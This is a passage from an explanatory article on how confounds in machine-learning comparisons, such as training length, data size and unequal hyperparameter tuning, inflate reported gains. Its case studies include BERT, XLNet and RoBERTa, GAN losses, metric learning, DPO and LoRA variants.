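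Training the small model longer on more text had a much larger effect. With batches of 8,000, it scored 84.6% after 31,000 steps on 16 gigabytes and 87.6% after 500,000 steps on 160 gigabytes. The second score is a point above that of BERT-Large, which has more than twice as many parameters. The amount of training probably explains much of the 2.4 points too, but Liu and colleagues did not report results for a full-size RoBERTa trained on only as many sequences as BERT, which would settle the question.

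In the remaining RoBERTa rows, ten times as much text adds 0.3 points and five times as many steps add 0.9. These gains depend on the order in which the changes were made. On books and Wikipedia alone, 100,000 steps amount to roughly a hundred passes over the text, and 500,000 would be more than five hundred, so the extra text might add more than 0.3 points in a run of that length. Liu and colleagues also point out that their larger collection is more varied, so the 0.3 points combine the effects of size and variety.

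### The contribution of the permutation objective

XLNet's ablation separates the effect of the objective from that of the rest of the network better than the large runs do. Yang and colleagues trained several models of BERT-Base's size on BERT's text and reported the median of five runs for each. One model combined BERT's masked objective with XLNet's Transformer-XL backbone and its data pipeline, which feeds text in both directions.

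On SQuAD 2.0, a test of questions about paragraphs in which some questions have no answer, BERT-Base had an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answers) of 76.30. The new backbone and pipeline raised it to 79.56, and the permutation objective then raised it to 81.33. The objective, the paper's main idea, thus accounts for 1.77 of the 5.03 points gained, about a third. On MNLI, it accounts for about two-thirds of the gain, 0.96 of 1.50 points. Accuracy there rose from 84.34% to 84.88% with the backbone and pipeline and then to 85.84% with the objective. On SST-2, where models judge whether a film review is positive, neither step made a noticeable difference.

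The memory that XLNet takes from Transformer-XL plausibly explains part of this pattern. It carries information across long passages, and SQuAD uses whole paragraphs while MNLI uses pairs of sentences. When Yang and colleagues removed the memory from a slightly different version of XLNet, the score fell by 0.83 points on SQuAD 2.0 and by 0.31 on MNLI.

The ablation adds the backbone first and the objective second, so it measures the objective's effect only on Transformer-XL. It lacks a fourth model, with the permutation objective on BERT's ordinary backbone, that would show whether the two changes interact. The second step may also include a smaller change, XLNet's prediction of runs of consecutive words. Removing this feature lowered the score by 0.37 points on SQuAD 2.0 and 0.14 on MNLI.

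Some of the improvement credited to the Transformer-XL backbone in XLNet's ablation may have come from better training, which BERT could also have had. Liu and colleagues trained BERT-Base for its original number of steps with the original batch size, but they used full-length sequences, fresh masking and retuned optimizer settings, and dropped next-sentence prediction. Their best version scored 79.7 on SQuAD 2.0, slightly more than Yang and colleagues got by training a Transformer-XL of the same size with the masked objective. It beat the published BERT-Base by 3.4 points, and two of those points came from the new implementation, with its longer sequences and retuned optimizer, before any change to the masking or input format.

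XLNet still led this stronger baseline by 1.6 points on SQuAD 2.0 and 1.1 on MNLI. Its MNLI lead over the best of the three large BERT variants was also 1.1 points. In these comparisons on equal text, the permutation objective and the architecture that came with it added about one point on MNLI, a third of the lead in the original comparison.

### The reversal over next-sentence prediction

In the ablation by Devlin and colleagues, removing next-sentence prediction lowered accuracy on QNLI, a GLUE task on matching questions to answers, from 88.4% to 84.9%. It lowered scores on MNLI and the first version of SQuAD by about half a point each. But less than a year later, Liu and colleagues found that BERT did as well or slightly better without it. Yang and colleagues found that adding it to XLNet lowered the score by 1.15 points on SQuAD 2.0 and 0.31 on MNLI, and raised it by only 0.1 on RACE,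 a set of reading questions from English exams in China.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the two teams may have removed different parts of next-sentence prediction, which consists of a term in the loss and an input made of two spans, half of the time from unrelated places. Two shorter spans give the network less continuous text to learn from than one long span. If Devlin and colleagues deleted the loss term but kept the paired inputs, their ablated model still had this disadvantage, with no benefit to offset it. Liu and colleagues removed both parts and filled each input with continuous text.

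The experiments in the RoBERTa paper support the idea that the input matters. Shortening the two spans to single sentences while keeping the next-sentence prediction loss lowered MNLI accuracy from 84.0% to 82.9%, even though larger batches kept the number of tokens similar. The paper does not test paired inputs without the loss, which it suggests Devlin and colleagues may have used.

Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz (2020), in *On Losses for Modern Language Models*, compared three versions of BERT-Base: one trained only on masked words, one that added next-sentence prediction, and one that kept the split inputs of next-sentence prediction but dropped its loss. They concluded that next-sentence prediction harms training because it splits the context and because telling two documents apart teaches the network little about meaning. The first finding fits Liu and colleagues' suggestion that the original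 BERT ablation may have removed the loss but kept the split inputs, though it can't show what Devlin and colleagues actually ran.

The harm from next-sentence prediction is also larger than chance would explain, at least in short training runs. After 10 billion tokens, the model trained only to predict masked words averaged 78.8 on GLUE, and the one also trained on next-sentence prediction averaged 77.5. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz trained each model five times and found standard deviations of about 0.2 points, so the 1.3-point gap is more than four times the standard error of the difference between two single runs. Other sentence-level objectives did better. For example, training the model to choose the next sentence from a set of candidates raised the average to 80.3.

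An ablation table can therefore show a drop in performance from removing a component when the experiment keeps the old input format, which exists only to serve that component. The drop is then wrongly attributed to the component's absence, when the old format caused it.

### Whether the rivals would also improve

Liu and colleagues wrote that their results "raise questions about the source of recently reported improvements". They suspected that objective and architecture might matter less than ordinary details such as dataset size and training length. Their evidence firmly supports one part of this, that XLNet's original 3.2-point lead over BERT did not measure the value of the new objective. BERT's masked objective, without permutations or Transformer-XL, reached 90.2% on MNLI, above XLNet's published 89.8%.

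The RoBERTa paper did not give XLNet the same treatment as BERT, and it acknowledges in a footnote that other methods might also improve with more tuning. It compared a carefully tuned BERT with XLNet as published, which reversed the usual unfair comparison by giving the older method the extra tuning.

Yang and colleagues replied in the final version of their paper, in January 2020. They retrained XLNet-Large with RoBERTa's hyperparameters, including its batch size, peak learning rate and 500,000 steps. MNLI accuracy rose from 89.8% to 90.8%, which put XLNet ahead again, but only by 0.6 points. The gain confirmed the footnote's point that the newer method also had room to improve.

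It is unclear how much of the 0.6 points is due to the permutation objective. The two models still differ in their backbone, and XLNet's training text came from other sources and was about a fifth smaller. The smaller collection should, if anything, have lowered XLNet's score, unless its text suited the test better. Repeated fine-tuning runs also do not show how much a score would change if pretraining were rerun from another seed. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz measured that variation only for small models and short runs.

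Two conclusions hold despite these doubts. Longer training and more text improved models trained with either objective, by at least as much as the difference between the objectives. With equal text and training, XLNet's combined changes still gave it a lead of about one point on MNLI, and its ablation suggests that the objective accounts for more than half of that lead. The evidence does not show how much the objective contributes at the larger size. It also covers only tasks in which a fine-tuned model classifies text or finds an answer in it, so it does not show which objective is better for generating text.

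Measuring the objective's share of the improvement at full size would require training every combination of two objectives, two backbones and two collections of text, for a total of eight runs. Liu and colleagues needed about a day on 1,024 GPUs to train for 100,000 steps. At that rate, eight runs of 500,000 steps would take about forty days on the same machines, not counting tuning.

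## Other new training objectives retested under equal conditions

Retraining XLNet in every combination would have taken a lot of compute, but many other objectives have been developed on models small enough to train hundreds of times. Researchers have retested old and new methods under the same conditions for word embeddings, image generators, image search and, more recently, several ways of training language models. In most of these retests, the new objective kept part of its lead, but only on some tasks. The retests cannot show how often this happens in general, because people tend to retest the gains they already doubt.

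### Predicting words or counting them

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, built so that words with similar meanings get similar lists. The older method counts how often each word *w* occurs near each context word *c* and compares the result with chance:

PMI(*w*, *c*) = log [ *P*(*w*, *c*) / (*P*(*w*) × *P*(*c*)) ]

Researchers usually set negative values to zero, and they may then compress the table with singular value decomposition (SVD). The 2013 program word2vec learns by prediction instead. Its main objective trains the lists to distinguish real pairs of word and context from *k* random ones. In 2014 Baroni and colleagues compared the two approaches and found that prediction did better on many tasks.

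Levy and Goldberg had given a reason to doubt this by showing that word2vec's objective is at its best when the product of the two lists equals PMI(*w*, *c*) − log *k*, so word2vec in effect compresses nearly the same table. In *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015) applied word2vec's design choices to the counting methods where they could be transferred. One of these choices is to raise the context counts to the power 0.75, which corrects PMI's bias towards rare words. They built 672 sets of embeddings from the same 1.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia, chose the settings on one half of each test and scored them on the other.

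On six tests of word similarity, with a window of two words on each side, SVD's average correlation with human ratings was 0.633 and word2vec's was 0.630. On Google's analogy questions ("Paris is to France as Tokyo is to …"), the best prediction method scored 71.4% and the best counting method 67.7%. A large gap remained only on Microsoft's analogies between word forms, such as *good* to *best* and *smart* to *smartest*, where word2vec scored 64.5% and counting 53.5%. Levy and colleagues conjecture that prediction makes better use of function words, or of the negative associations that the counting table discards.

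They also traced the contrary 2014 result to its settings. Baroni and colleagues had run word2vec with its smoothing and the counting methods without it. They had also used the textbook version of SVD, which lowered average similarity scores from 0.61 to 0.55 in the retest.

### Seven losses for image generators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) pairs a generator, which turns random numbers into images, with a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. The discriminator outputs *D*(*x*), its estimate of the probability that image *x* is real. The original "minimax" generator minimises the average of log(1 − *D*(*x*)) over its own images. The "non-saturating" version, from the same 2014 paper, minimises the average of −log *D*(*x*), which gives it a stronger training signal. In the Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), *D*(*x*) can be any number, the generator minimises the average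 of −*D*(*x*), and a limit on the discriminator's weights keeps *D* smooth. WGAN-GP replaces that limit with a penalty.

*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven such losses. The researchers used the same architecture, optimizer, batch size and number of passes over the data for every loss, except that BEGAN's discriminator has to be a different kind of network. They tried 100 random hyperparameter settings for each loss on each dataset, then reran the best setting 50 times with new random seeds. The table gives the average Fréchet inception distance for five of the losses. This metric compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower scores are better.

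| Loss | Digits (MNIST) | Clothes (Fashion-MNIST) | Objects (CIFAR-10) | Faces (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Non-saturating | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |

Lucic and colleagues came to the well-known conclusion that most of the models can reach similar scores with enough tuning, and that none consistently beats the non-saturating GAN. But their results favor the newer losses more than that conclusion suggests. WGAN's average is better than the non-saturating GAN's on all four datasets, though only by 0.1 on digits. On faces, WGAN-GP nearly halves the distance, from the non-saturating GAN's 55 to 30, with standard deviations between reruns of about 3 and 1 respectively. On digits, however, WGAN-GP is the worst of the seven losses.

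The differences between losses were real, but they depended on the dataset and on how much tuning a user could do. When Lucic and colleagues took hyperparameter ranges that worked on images of clothes and applied them to other images, the non-saturating GAN still performed well, while WGAN was more sensitive to the change. These results come from one modest architecture and small images, and the researchers warn that larger networks might show greater differences between the losses. Later comparisons of large GANs do not settle whether this is so, because the systems differ in more than their loss. *StudioGAN* (2022), for example, reports that StyleGAN2 tends to make more varied but lower-quality images than BigGAN.

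### Thirteen years of metric learning

Metric learning trains a network to place images of the same thing close together, which is useful for image search. The contrastive loss, from 2006, works on pairs:

*L* = [*d*ₚ − *m*₁]₊ + [*m*₂ − *d*ₙ]₊

Here *d*ₚ is the distance between two images of the same class, *d*ₙ is the distance between images of different classes, and [ ]₊ means that negative values count as zero. The loss is therefore positive when matching images lie further apart than *m*₁ or mismatched ones lie closer than *m*₂. The triplet loss requires only that an image be closer to a match than to a mismatch by some margin. Dozens of refinements followed, and many papers reported accuracy more than twice that of the contrastive loss.

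*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) retested 13 losses from 2006 to 2019 on photographs of birds, cars and products. Every run started from the same pretrained network and used the same image cropping, batch size and basic optimizer settings. For each loss, an automatic search tried 50 settings of the loss's own hyperparameters and scored them on classes set aside from the training half of the data. The final scores are averages of ten runs.

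On birds, the nearest image showed the right species 68.1% of the time with the contrastive loss, and no newer method did better. On cars, CosFace scored 85.5% against 81.8% for the contrastive loss, and on products ArcFace scored 76.2% against 73.1%. Those two gains are real, since the 95% confidence intervals are less than half a point, but they are relative improvements of 4% to 5%, far below 100%. CosFace and ArcFace also come from face recognition, and metric-learning papers had consistently left such losses out of their comparisons.

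Much of the published progress came from a weak baseline. Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the low scores to a 2016 paper whose version of the contrastive loss used only half as many pairs as there were images in a batch, or 16 of a possible 496 pairs for a batch of 32. The 2016 paper also set the triplet margin to 1, when the best value is usually around 0.1. Later papers mostly copied the scores. Some also changed the network. Before any metric learning, a pretrained ResNet50 scored 48.7% on birds, against 41.1% for the GoogleNet used for the competing results.

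Using the same setting for every method can still favour some of them. FastAP, a loss that ranks the images within each batch, had the lowest score on the bird dataset with batches of 32, but it scored about as well as the others when Musgrave and colleagues raised the batch size to 256. They used batches of 32 in the main comparison, so FastAP's scores there probably understate how well it can perform.

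### Masked words or next words

For years, researchers considered BERT's masked-word prediction the right objective for classifying text and finding answers in it. But by 2025, the top models on a leading benchmark of text representations had first been trained to predict the next word. Those models were also much larger and trained on far more data.

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, removed that confounding by training 38 models on the same text in the same order. The models had 210 million to 1 billion parameters, and the standard runs used up to 100 billion tokens each. The masked models predicted between 20% and 50% of the tokens, compared with 15% in BERT.

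The researchers fine-tuned each model on twelve datasets with six learning rates and five seeds. These are the averages for the models with 610 million parameters:

| Pretraining objective | Classification | Named entities | Question answering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | 83.6 | 92.7 | 42.1 | 76.2 |
| Masked words, 40% hidden | 87.0 | 92.2 | 62.8 | 79.6 |
| Masked words, 20% hidden | 87.6 | 92.8 | 65.0 | 77.0 |
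| Next word for a quarter of the steps, then masked (40%) | 87.9 | 93.1 | 67.8 | 79.9 |

Here the older objective for these tasks does clearly better, except at picking out names. One condition still differs, because a next-word model uses only the words to the left in pretraining and has to start using the words on both sides in fine-tuning. The scores therefore compare each objective combined with its usual reading direction.

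The ranking also changes during training. On classification, next-word models led masked models by 78.6 to 72.5 after 5,000 steps but trailed by 83.5 to 86.4 after 40,000. A likely reason is that next-word training learns faster at first because it predicts every token, while masked training predicts only the hidden ones. That makes next-word training a good warm-up, and the mixed schedule in the last row beat masked training with 40% of tokens hidden on all four kinds of task. Part of this lead comes from the choice of baseline. Against the model with 20% hidden, the lead falls from 0.9 points to 0.3 in classification and from 5.0 to 2.8 in question answering.

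*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) compared masked and next-word training on up to 2 trillion tokens. Its Ettin models come in pairs with the same data, architecture and recipe, differing only in the objective and the direction of reading. On MNLI, the sentence-pair task from the BERT comparisons, a masked model with 150 million parameters scored 89.2%, while a next-word model with 400 million scored 88.2%. The next-word models were better at generating text, a comparison missing from the BERT and XLNet experiments. At 1 billion parameters, a masked model given another 50 billion tokens of next-word training still scored more than 6 points below the model trained on next-word prediction from the start. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 18.9%, compared with 32.0% for the next-word model.

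The two studies seem to disagree about switching objectives. Weller and colleagues found that next-word models converted to masked prediction never caught up with models that had used it from the start. They suspect that the mixed schedule succeeded only because training was limited to 100 billion tokens. But their conversion took up about 2.5% of training, while the mixed schedule gave masked prediction three quarters. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried a short conversion, with 2,000 steps of masked prediction after 42,000 of next-word prediction, the model scored only 78.2% on MNLI, against 82.9% for masked training throughout. After 22,000 extra steps, the converted model was ahead, by 84.0% to 83.3%. The share of training spent on the second objective may therefore explain the disagreement just as well as the total amount of training does. A run of 2 trillion tokens that switched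 objectives a quarter of the way through would test this.

### Learning from preferences

Developers usually finish a language model by training it on preferences, which are pairs of responses to a prompt with a label saying which is better. One route first trains a reward model to score the chosen response above the rejected one. The language model then writes responses of its own, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO adjusts it to earn higher scores without straying far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and minimises, over the labelled pairs,

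−log σ( β log [π(*y*_c | *x*) / π₀(*y*_c | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*_r | *x*) / π₀(*y*_r | *x*)] )

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*_c and *y*_r are the chosen and rejected responses, π is the probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is the probability under the starting model. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one, and β controls how close the trained model stays to the starting model.

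Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, varied the data and the algorithm separately. They started from Tülu 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model that averaged 56.8 across six skill categories. Training it with DPO on each of 14 preference datasets gave averages from 51.5 to 61.0. They then ran PPO and DPO on the same preference pairs from five datasets. PPO scored higher on all five, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and by 0.7 on average. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding but 2.5 lower in truthfulness.

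The data therefore mattered more, though the two ranges are not quite comparable, since the best and worst of 14 options tend to lie further apart than two options do. The lowest score also comes from training on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, which cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Without the two Arena datasets, the range is still 56.2 to 61.0, several times PPO's advantage. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) supports the same ordering. It keeps DPO fixed and reports that a smaller mixture, selected by quality, outperforms larger single datasets.

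Researchers have proposed many variants of DPO, as they did with GANs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes several: IPO allows for noise in the labels, SimPO averages the log-probabilities of a response's tokens instead of adding them up, and ORPO adds a term, similar to ordinary fine-tuning, that pulls the model towards the chosen response. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) tested 20 variants on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with five seeds each, and found none significantly better than plain DPO. It measured an effect of about 1 point from the loss function and about 50 points from model size. The paper also draws the comparison with GANs.

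ORPO was not significantly better than DPO, but five seeds can't rule out a useful gain. ORPO averaged 53.9% and DPO 49.8%, a lead of about four points with a *p*-value of 0.013. That would meet the usual threshold of 0.05, but the study rightly required 0.0026 because it tested so many variants. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds, so ORPO would have needed a lead of roughly six points to pass. The estimate of about 1 point is close to the spread among methods that keep a reference model (the π₀ in the formula), and ORPO doesn't use one.

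*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also compared variants from four starting models and found ORPO ahead on tests of instruction following and mathematics, while other variants led on other benchmarks. ORPO's lead may therefore be real in some settings, perhaps because of its fine-tuning term. More seeds and separate tuning for each method would help test this. Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, found that DPO depends strongly on its learning rate and β, and that both need tuning for the particular model, dataset and evaluation. The loss on held-out preference pairs is a poor guide to the best values. Researchers who rely on it could easily choose the wrong setting for DPO and then credit a variant with the difference.

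### Diffusion when text is scarce

Masked diffusion is the most recent alternative to next-word prediction. It hides a random share of the tokens, from almost none to all, and trains the network to fill them in. To generate text, the model starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several steps. The objective is similar to BERT's, except that the masking rate varies.

In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 next-word models, varying the amount of unique text, the model size and the number of passes over the text. When text was scarce, the diffusion models reached a lower loss on unseen text and also did better on other tasks. The measured loss of a diffusion model is an upper limit on its exact loss, so the comparison may understate the diffusion models' lead.

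Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute the advantage to the variety of orders in which a diffusion model learns to predict words. On a second pass through the same text, a next-word model is trained on exactly the same problems and can begin to memorise the answers, but a diffusion model is given new gaps to fill. Repeated text may therefore favour diffusion. Next-word training learns from every token, which gives it an advantage on fresh text. This fits with the experiments of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, who used each piece of text only once and found that next-word training learned faster at first.

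Regularisation, such as a penalty on large parameters, also discourages a network from memorising its training text. A next-word model that sees the same text many times may need much stronger regularisation than one that sees each page once. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studies this kind of next-word baseline. Whether such a baseline closes the gap between the two objectives is unsettled. A fair test would train models with both objectives on the same small collection of text, tuning the regularisation and the number of passes separately for each.

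## How unequal tuning makes an older method look weaker

Tuning each method separately matters in nearly every comparison between an old method and a new one, including tests of diffusion against next-word training. Researchers usually put more effort into tuning their own method, so it can score higher without being better. More attempts give it more chances of a high score, and settings that suit it may not suit the old method.

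### The best of many trials

Suppose a researcher trains the same network many times with different hyperparameter settings, and the scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, a single trial scores 80, the best of 10 scores about 81.5, and the best of 100 scores about 82.5. If a paper reported one trial as the baseline and the best of 100 as a new method, the new method would appear about 2.5 points better, even though the two methods are the same.

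Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that one trial scores *x* or less, and *f*(*x*) the matching probability density. If the trials are independent, all *n* of them score *x* or less with probability *F*(*x*)^*n*. The average best score is therefore

E[best of *n*] = ∫ *x* · *n* · *F*(*x*)^(*n*−1) · *f*(*x*) d*x*

For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this works out as μ + σ*e*, where *e* depends only on the number of trials:

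| Trials | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e* | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.25 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

The early trials matter most. Going from 1 trial to 10 adds about 1.5 standard deviations to the expected best score, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.7. A small difference in the number of trials matters little if both methods have had plenty, but a baseline with a single trial is at a serious disadvantage. In the invented four-point example, the new model had 50 trials and the baseline had one. If the standard deviation of scores across settings were one point, tuning alone would account for about 2.2 of the four points.

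Real scores do not follow a bell curve this neatly. In *Black Magic in Deep Learning*, Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a small image classifier with 320 random settings and got an average accuracy of 41.8%, with a standard deviation of 24.3 points. The formula would put the best of 100 such trials at about 103%, above the 100% maximum, so the gains must shrink as a method nears its ceiling. The baseline's one setting is also usually a published default rather than a random choice. Defaults tend to be better than average, so the unfair advantage is smaller than the formula suggests.

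Some of the gain from extra trials is real, since a better learning rate still helps when the researcher retrains the network. But this gain comes from the search, which could have improved the baseline too. The rest is luck with the random seed. If luck accounts for half of the variance between trials, the winning setting will on average lose half of its lead over the mean when someone reruns it with a new seed.

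Trial counts also don't measure the skill of the person choosing the trials. Anand and colleagues gave 31 people up to two hours each to tune a classifier, with the same data, hardware and random seed. People with more experience of deep learning reached higher accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.60) and needed fewer tries, while novices relied more on guessing. Even the experts differed by as much as 5%. This was one small task, but it suggests that two methods given the same number of trials may not be equally well tuned, since the inventors of a new method know it far better than they know the baseline.

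### One learning rate for two methods

Shared settings can favour one method over another, as the batch size of 32 did in the retest of image-search losses. To see why a shared learning rate does so, take a network with a single parameter θ and a loss of ½λθ², a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at zero. The number λ measures how sharply the curve bends. Each training step moves θ against the slope, λθ, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η:

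new θ = θ − ηλθ = (1 − ηλ)θ

Training reaches the lowest point in one step if η = 1/λ. If η is more than 2/λ, every step ends further from that point than the one before, and training fails.

Suppose an old method has λ = 1 and a new one has λ = 10. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new method reaches the minimum in one step, while the old one still has 35% of the distance to go after ten. With a learning rate of 1, the old method reaches the minimum in one step, while the new one's distance from it grows ninefold at each step. Researchers who developed the new method at 0.1 and reused that rate for the baseline would report a large improvement, even though each method finishes in one step at its own best rate.

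### The LSTM in 2017

The LSTM is an early and influential example. By 2017, two newer networks, the recurrent highway network and a design found by automated search called NAS, had overtaken it in published results. Like the LSTM, both read text one token at a time. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom retested all three with an automatic tuner in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017). The tuner adjusted six or seven hyperparameters, including the learning rate and several kinds of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to discourage memorising. It ran about 1,500 trials for one LSTM.

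The main test used Penn Treebank, a small collection of text. The scores are perplexities, which roughly measure how many equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| | Earlier published result | After tuning, 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million parameters) | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 (25 million) | 59.7 |

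All three models improved, but the LSTM gained 10.7 points and the others gained 3.2 and 4.3. This is what we would expect if the newer designs had already had most of their tuning. Melis and colleagues think this was probably true of the highway network, because inventors can hardly avoid tuning a model while they develop it. NAS's original developers had used a grid search and similar regularisation.

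Melis and colleagues also measured how much worse a model does with hyperparameters tuned on a different dataset. On Wikitext-2, a one-layer LSTM had a perplexity of 76.3 with the hyperparameters that were best for Penn Treebank and 65.9 with those tuned on Wikitext-2. Earlier papers had reused hyperparameters in this way, and the 10-point difference is larger than most of the gaps between architectures that those papers were meant to measure.

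Luck played a smaller part. When Melis and colleagues retrained their best models with new seeds, the results averaged about one standard deviation worse than the tuner's best scores. On Penn Treebank, that standard deviation was only about 0.4 points, less than the 1.0-point gap they treat as a reliable difference.

But their own comparison was slightly uneven, because on Penn Treebank and Wikitext-2 they tried LSTMs with one, two and four layers but NAS with only one. Among one-layer models on Penn Treebank, the LSTM scored 59.5 and NAS 59.7, which is a tie by their own standard. On Wikitext-2, the one-layer LSTM clearly beat NAS, by 3.9 points. On a third dataset, the LSTM only matched the highway network, and neither reached the highway network's published score, which came from about ten times as much training. The retest supports the claim that the LSTM was at least as good as its successors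 on small word-level datasets, which was enough to overturn the published ranking. Transformers have since replaced all three architectures.

### LoRA and its variants

The same thing has happened more recently with LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, a widely used way to fine-tune large language models cheaply. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in the model's weight matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix *W* and trains a small correction to it, so that an input *x* produces the output

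*h* = *Wx* + *BAx*

LoRA keeps a weight matrix *W* fixed, trains two smaller matrices *B* and *A*, and adds their product *BA* to *W* (leaving out a scaling factor). If *W* has *m* rows and *n* columns, *B* has *m* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *n* columns, where the rank *r* is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *B* starts at zero, so fine-tuning begins from the unmodified model.

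Researchers have proposed dozens of variants of LoRA. PiSSA starts *A* and *B* from the largest components of *W* instead of from random numbers and zeros. LoRA-GA starts them from the gradient, the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning would first move *W*. DoRA learns the size and direction of the weights separately. The reported gains are often large, such as about 10% for PiSSA on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and 37.2% for DoRA on common-sense questions.

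In *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), Lee, Ko and colleagues examined how settings were chosen in 64 papers on LoRA variants. Forty-six used a fixed learning rate, and only one tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together. Many of the papers that did some tuning reported only the best result, so readers can't tell whether the search covered each method's best setting.

Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned models with LoRA and up to nine variants, testing learning rates across several orders of magnitude. These are average accuracies on mathematics problems for Gemma-3-1B, a small model from Google, with a batch size of 64:

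| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00011 | 0.0002 | 0.00063 | 0.0011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 9.1% | 15.7% | 17.5% | 20.5% | 19.8% |
| PiSSA | 13.7% | 19.5% | 20.7% | 19.1% | 15.5% |

PiSSA beats LoRA by more than four points at a learning rate of 0.00002 but trails it by more than four points at 0.0011. When each method uses its own best learning rate, they differ by 0.2 points. Tuning other settings is a poor substitute for tuning the learning rate. At 0.00002, the best batch size brought PiSSA to only 16.1%.

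On Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, PiSSA's best learning rate was a tenth of LoRA's, and all ten methods finished within 0.84 points of one another. Chance alone would produce a range of about that size. On Gemma, accuracy at the best learning rates had standard deviations of roughly 0.3 to 0.8 points between runs. If the standard deviation on Qwen was 0.5 points, ten identical methods averaged over three runs each would typically spread over about 0.9 points.

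The differences were somewhat larger elsewhere. With four variants and models of up to 13 billion parameters, the best method beat the worst by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The gap also depended on the rank. In mathematics on Gemma, PiSSA trailed LoRA by up to 1.7 points at low ranks and led by 0.3 at the highest, while DoRA led by 1.1 at rank 8. These small advantages may be real, but three runs per setting are too few to be sure, and the advantages are far smaller than the gains in the original papers.

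The learning rates differ for a reason similar to the one in the one-parameter example. Lee and colleagues estimated the sharpest curvature of the loss at the start of fine-tuning, which corresponds to λ in that example. PiSSA's was about ten times LoRA's, which fits its ten times lower learning rate. The curvature for LoRA-GA and another variant, OLoRA, was up to 100 times higher than LoRA's, but their best learning rates were only about 18 times lower. Curvature at the start therefore predicts whether a method needs a higher or lower learning rate than LoRA better than it predicts by how much. It can't explain methods such as DoRA, which start from the same point as LoRA and diverge from it later.

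He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, reached a similar result with 20 variants and a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, which they fine-tuned on 100,000 mathematics examples. At a learning rate of 0.000001, LoRA-GA scored 64.06% on GSM8K and LoRA 52.82%, a lead of more than 11 points. After a sweep of eight learning rates, LoRA's best score was 75.51% and the best variant, LoRA+, reached 75.59%, a difference of one question out of the 1,319 in the GSM8K test set.

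He and colleagues trace LoRA's weakness at low learning rates to its small initial gradients. Because *B* starts at zero, *A* receives no gradient at first and the correction grows slowly. LoRA-GA's initial gradients are about 100 times larger. A higher learning rate makes up for LoRA's slow start, so LoRA-GA's faster start no longer gives it an advantage. The same explanation applies to batch size. At a fixed learning rate, raising the batch size to 256 meant fewer updates and cut LoRA's score from 72.71% to 65.28%, while LoRA-GA still performed well.

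A shared setting can hurt the newer method too. When He and colleagues added dropout, most methods hardly changed, but LoRA-GA fell from 72.02% to 51.33% because its starting values assume no dropout. They turned dropout off for the main comparison. If they had used dropout at the same rate for every method, they would have reported that LoRA-GA was a bad method.

The study by He and colleagues used one random seed, so its exact rankings mean little. But the two studies used different models and ranks, and LoRA caught up with its variants in both. Neither study shows that every variant is useless. Lee and colleagues note that LoRA-One's developers swept the learning rate and still reported a lead of about 2% over LoRA on Llama. Some variants may also better preserve what the model had already learned, which accuracy on the new task does not measure.

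### How widespread the problem is

*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 107 papers that had re-examined machine learning results. Comparisons with unequal tuning budgets or mismatched networks recurred in image search, graph networks, image generation and several other areas. In document search, a non-neural method from 2004 outperformed the neural methods developed up to 2019. For graph data, such as networks of linked documents, simple statistical classifiers with well-chosen inputs performed about as well as neural networks and ran far faster. The 107 papers were mostly critiques, so the review shows how many fields have the problem but not what share of results it affects.

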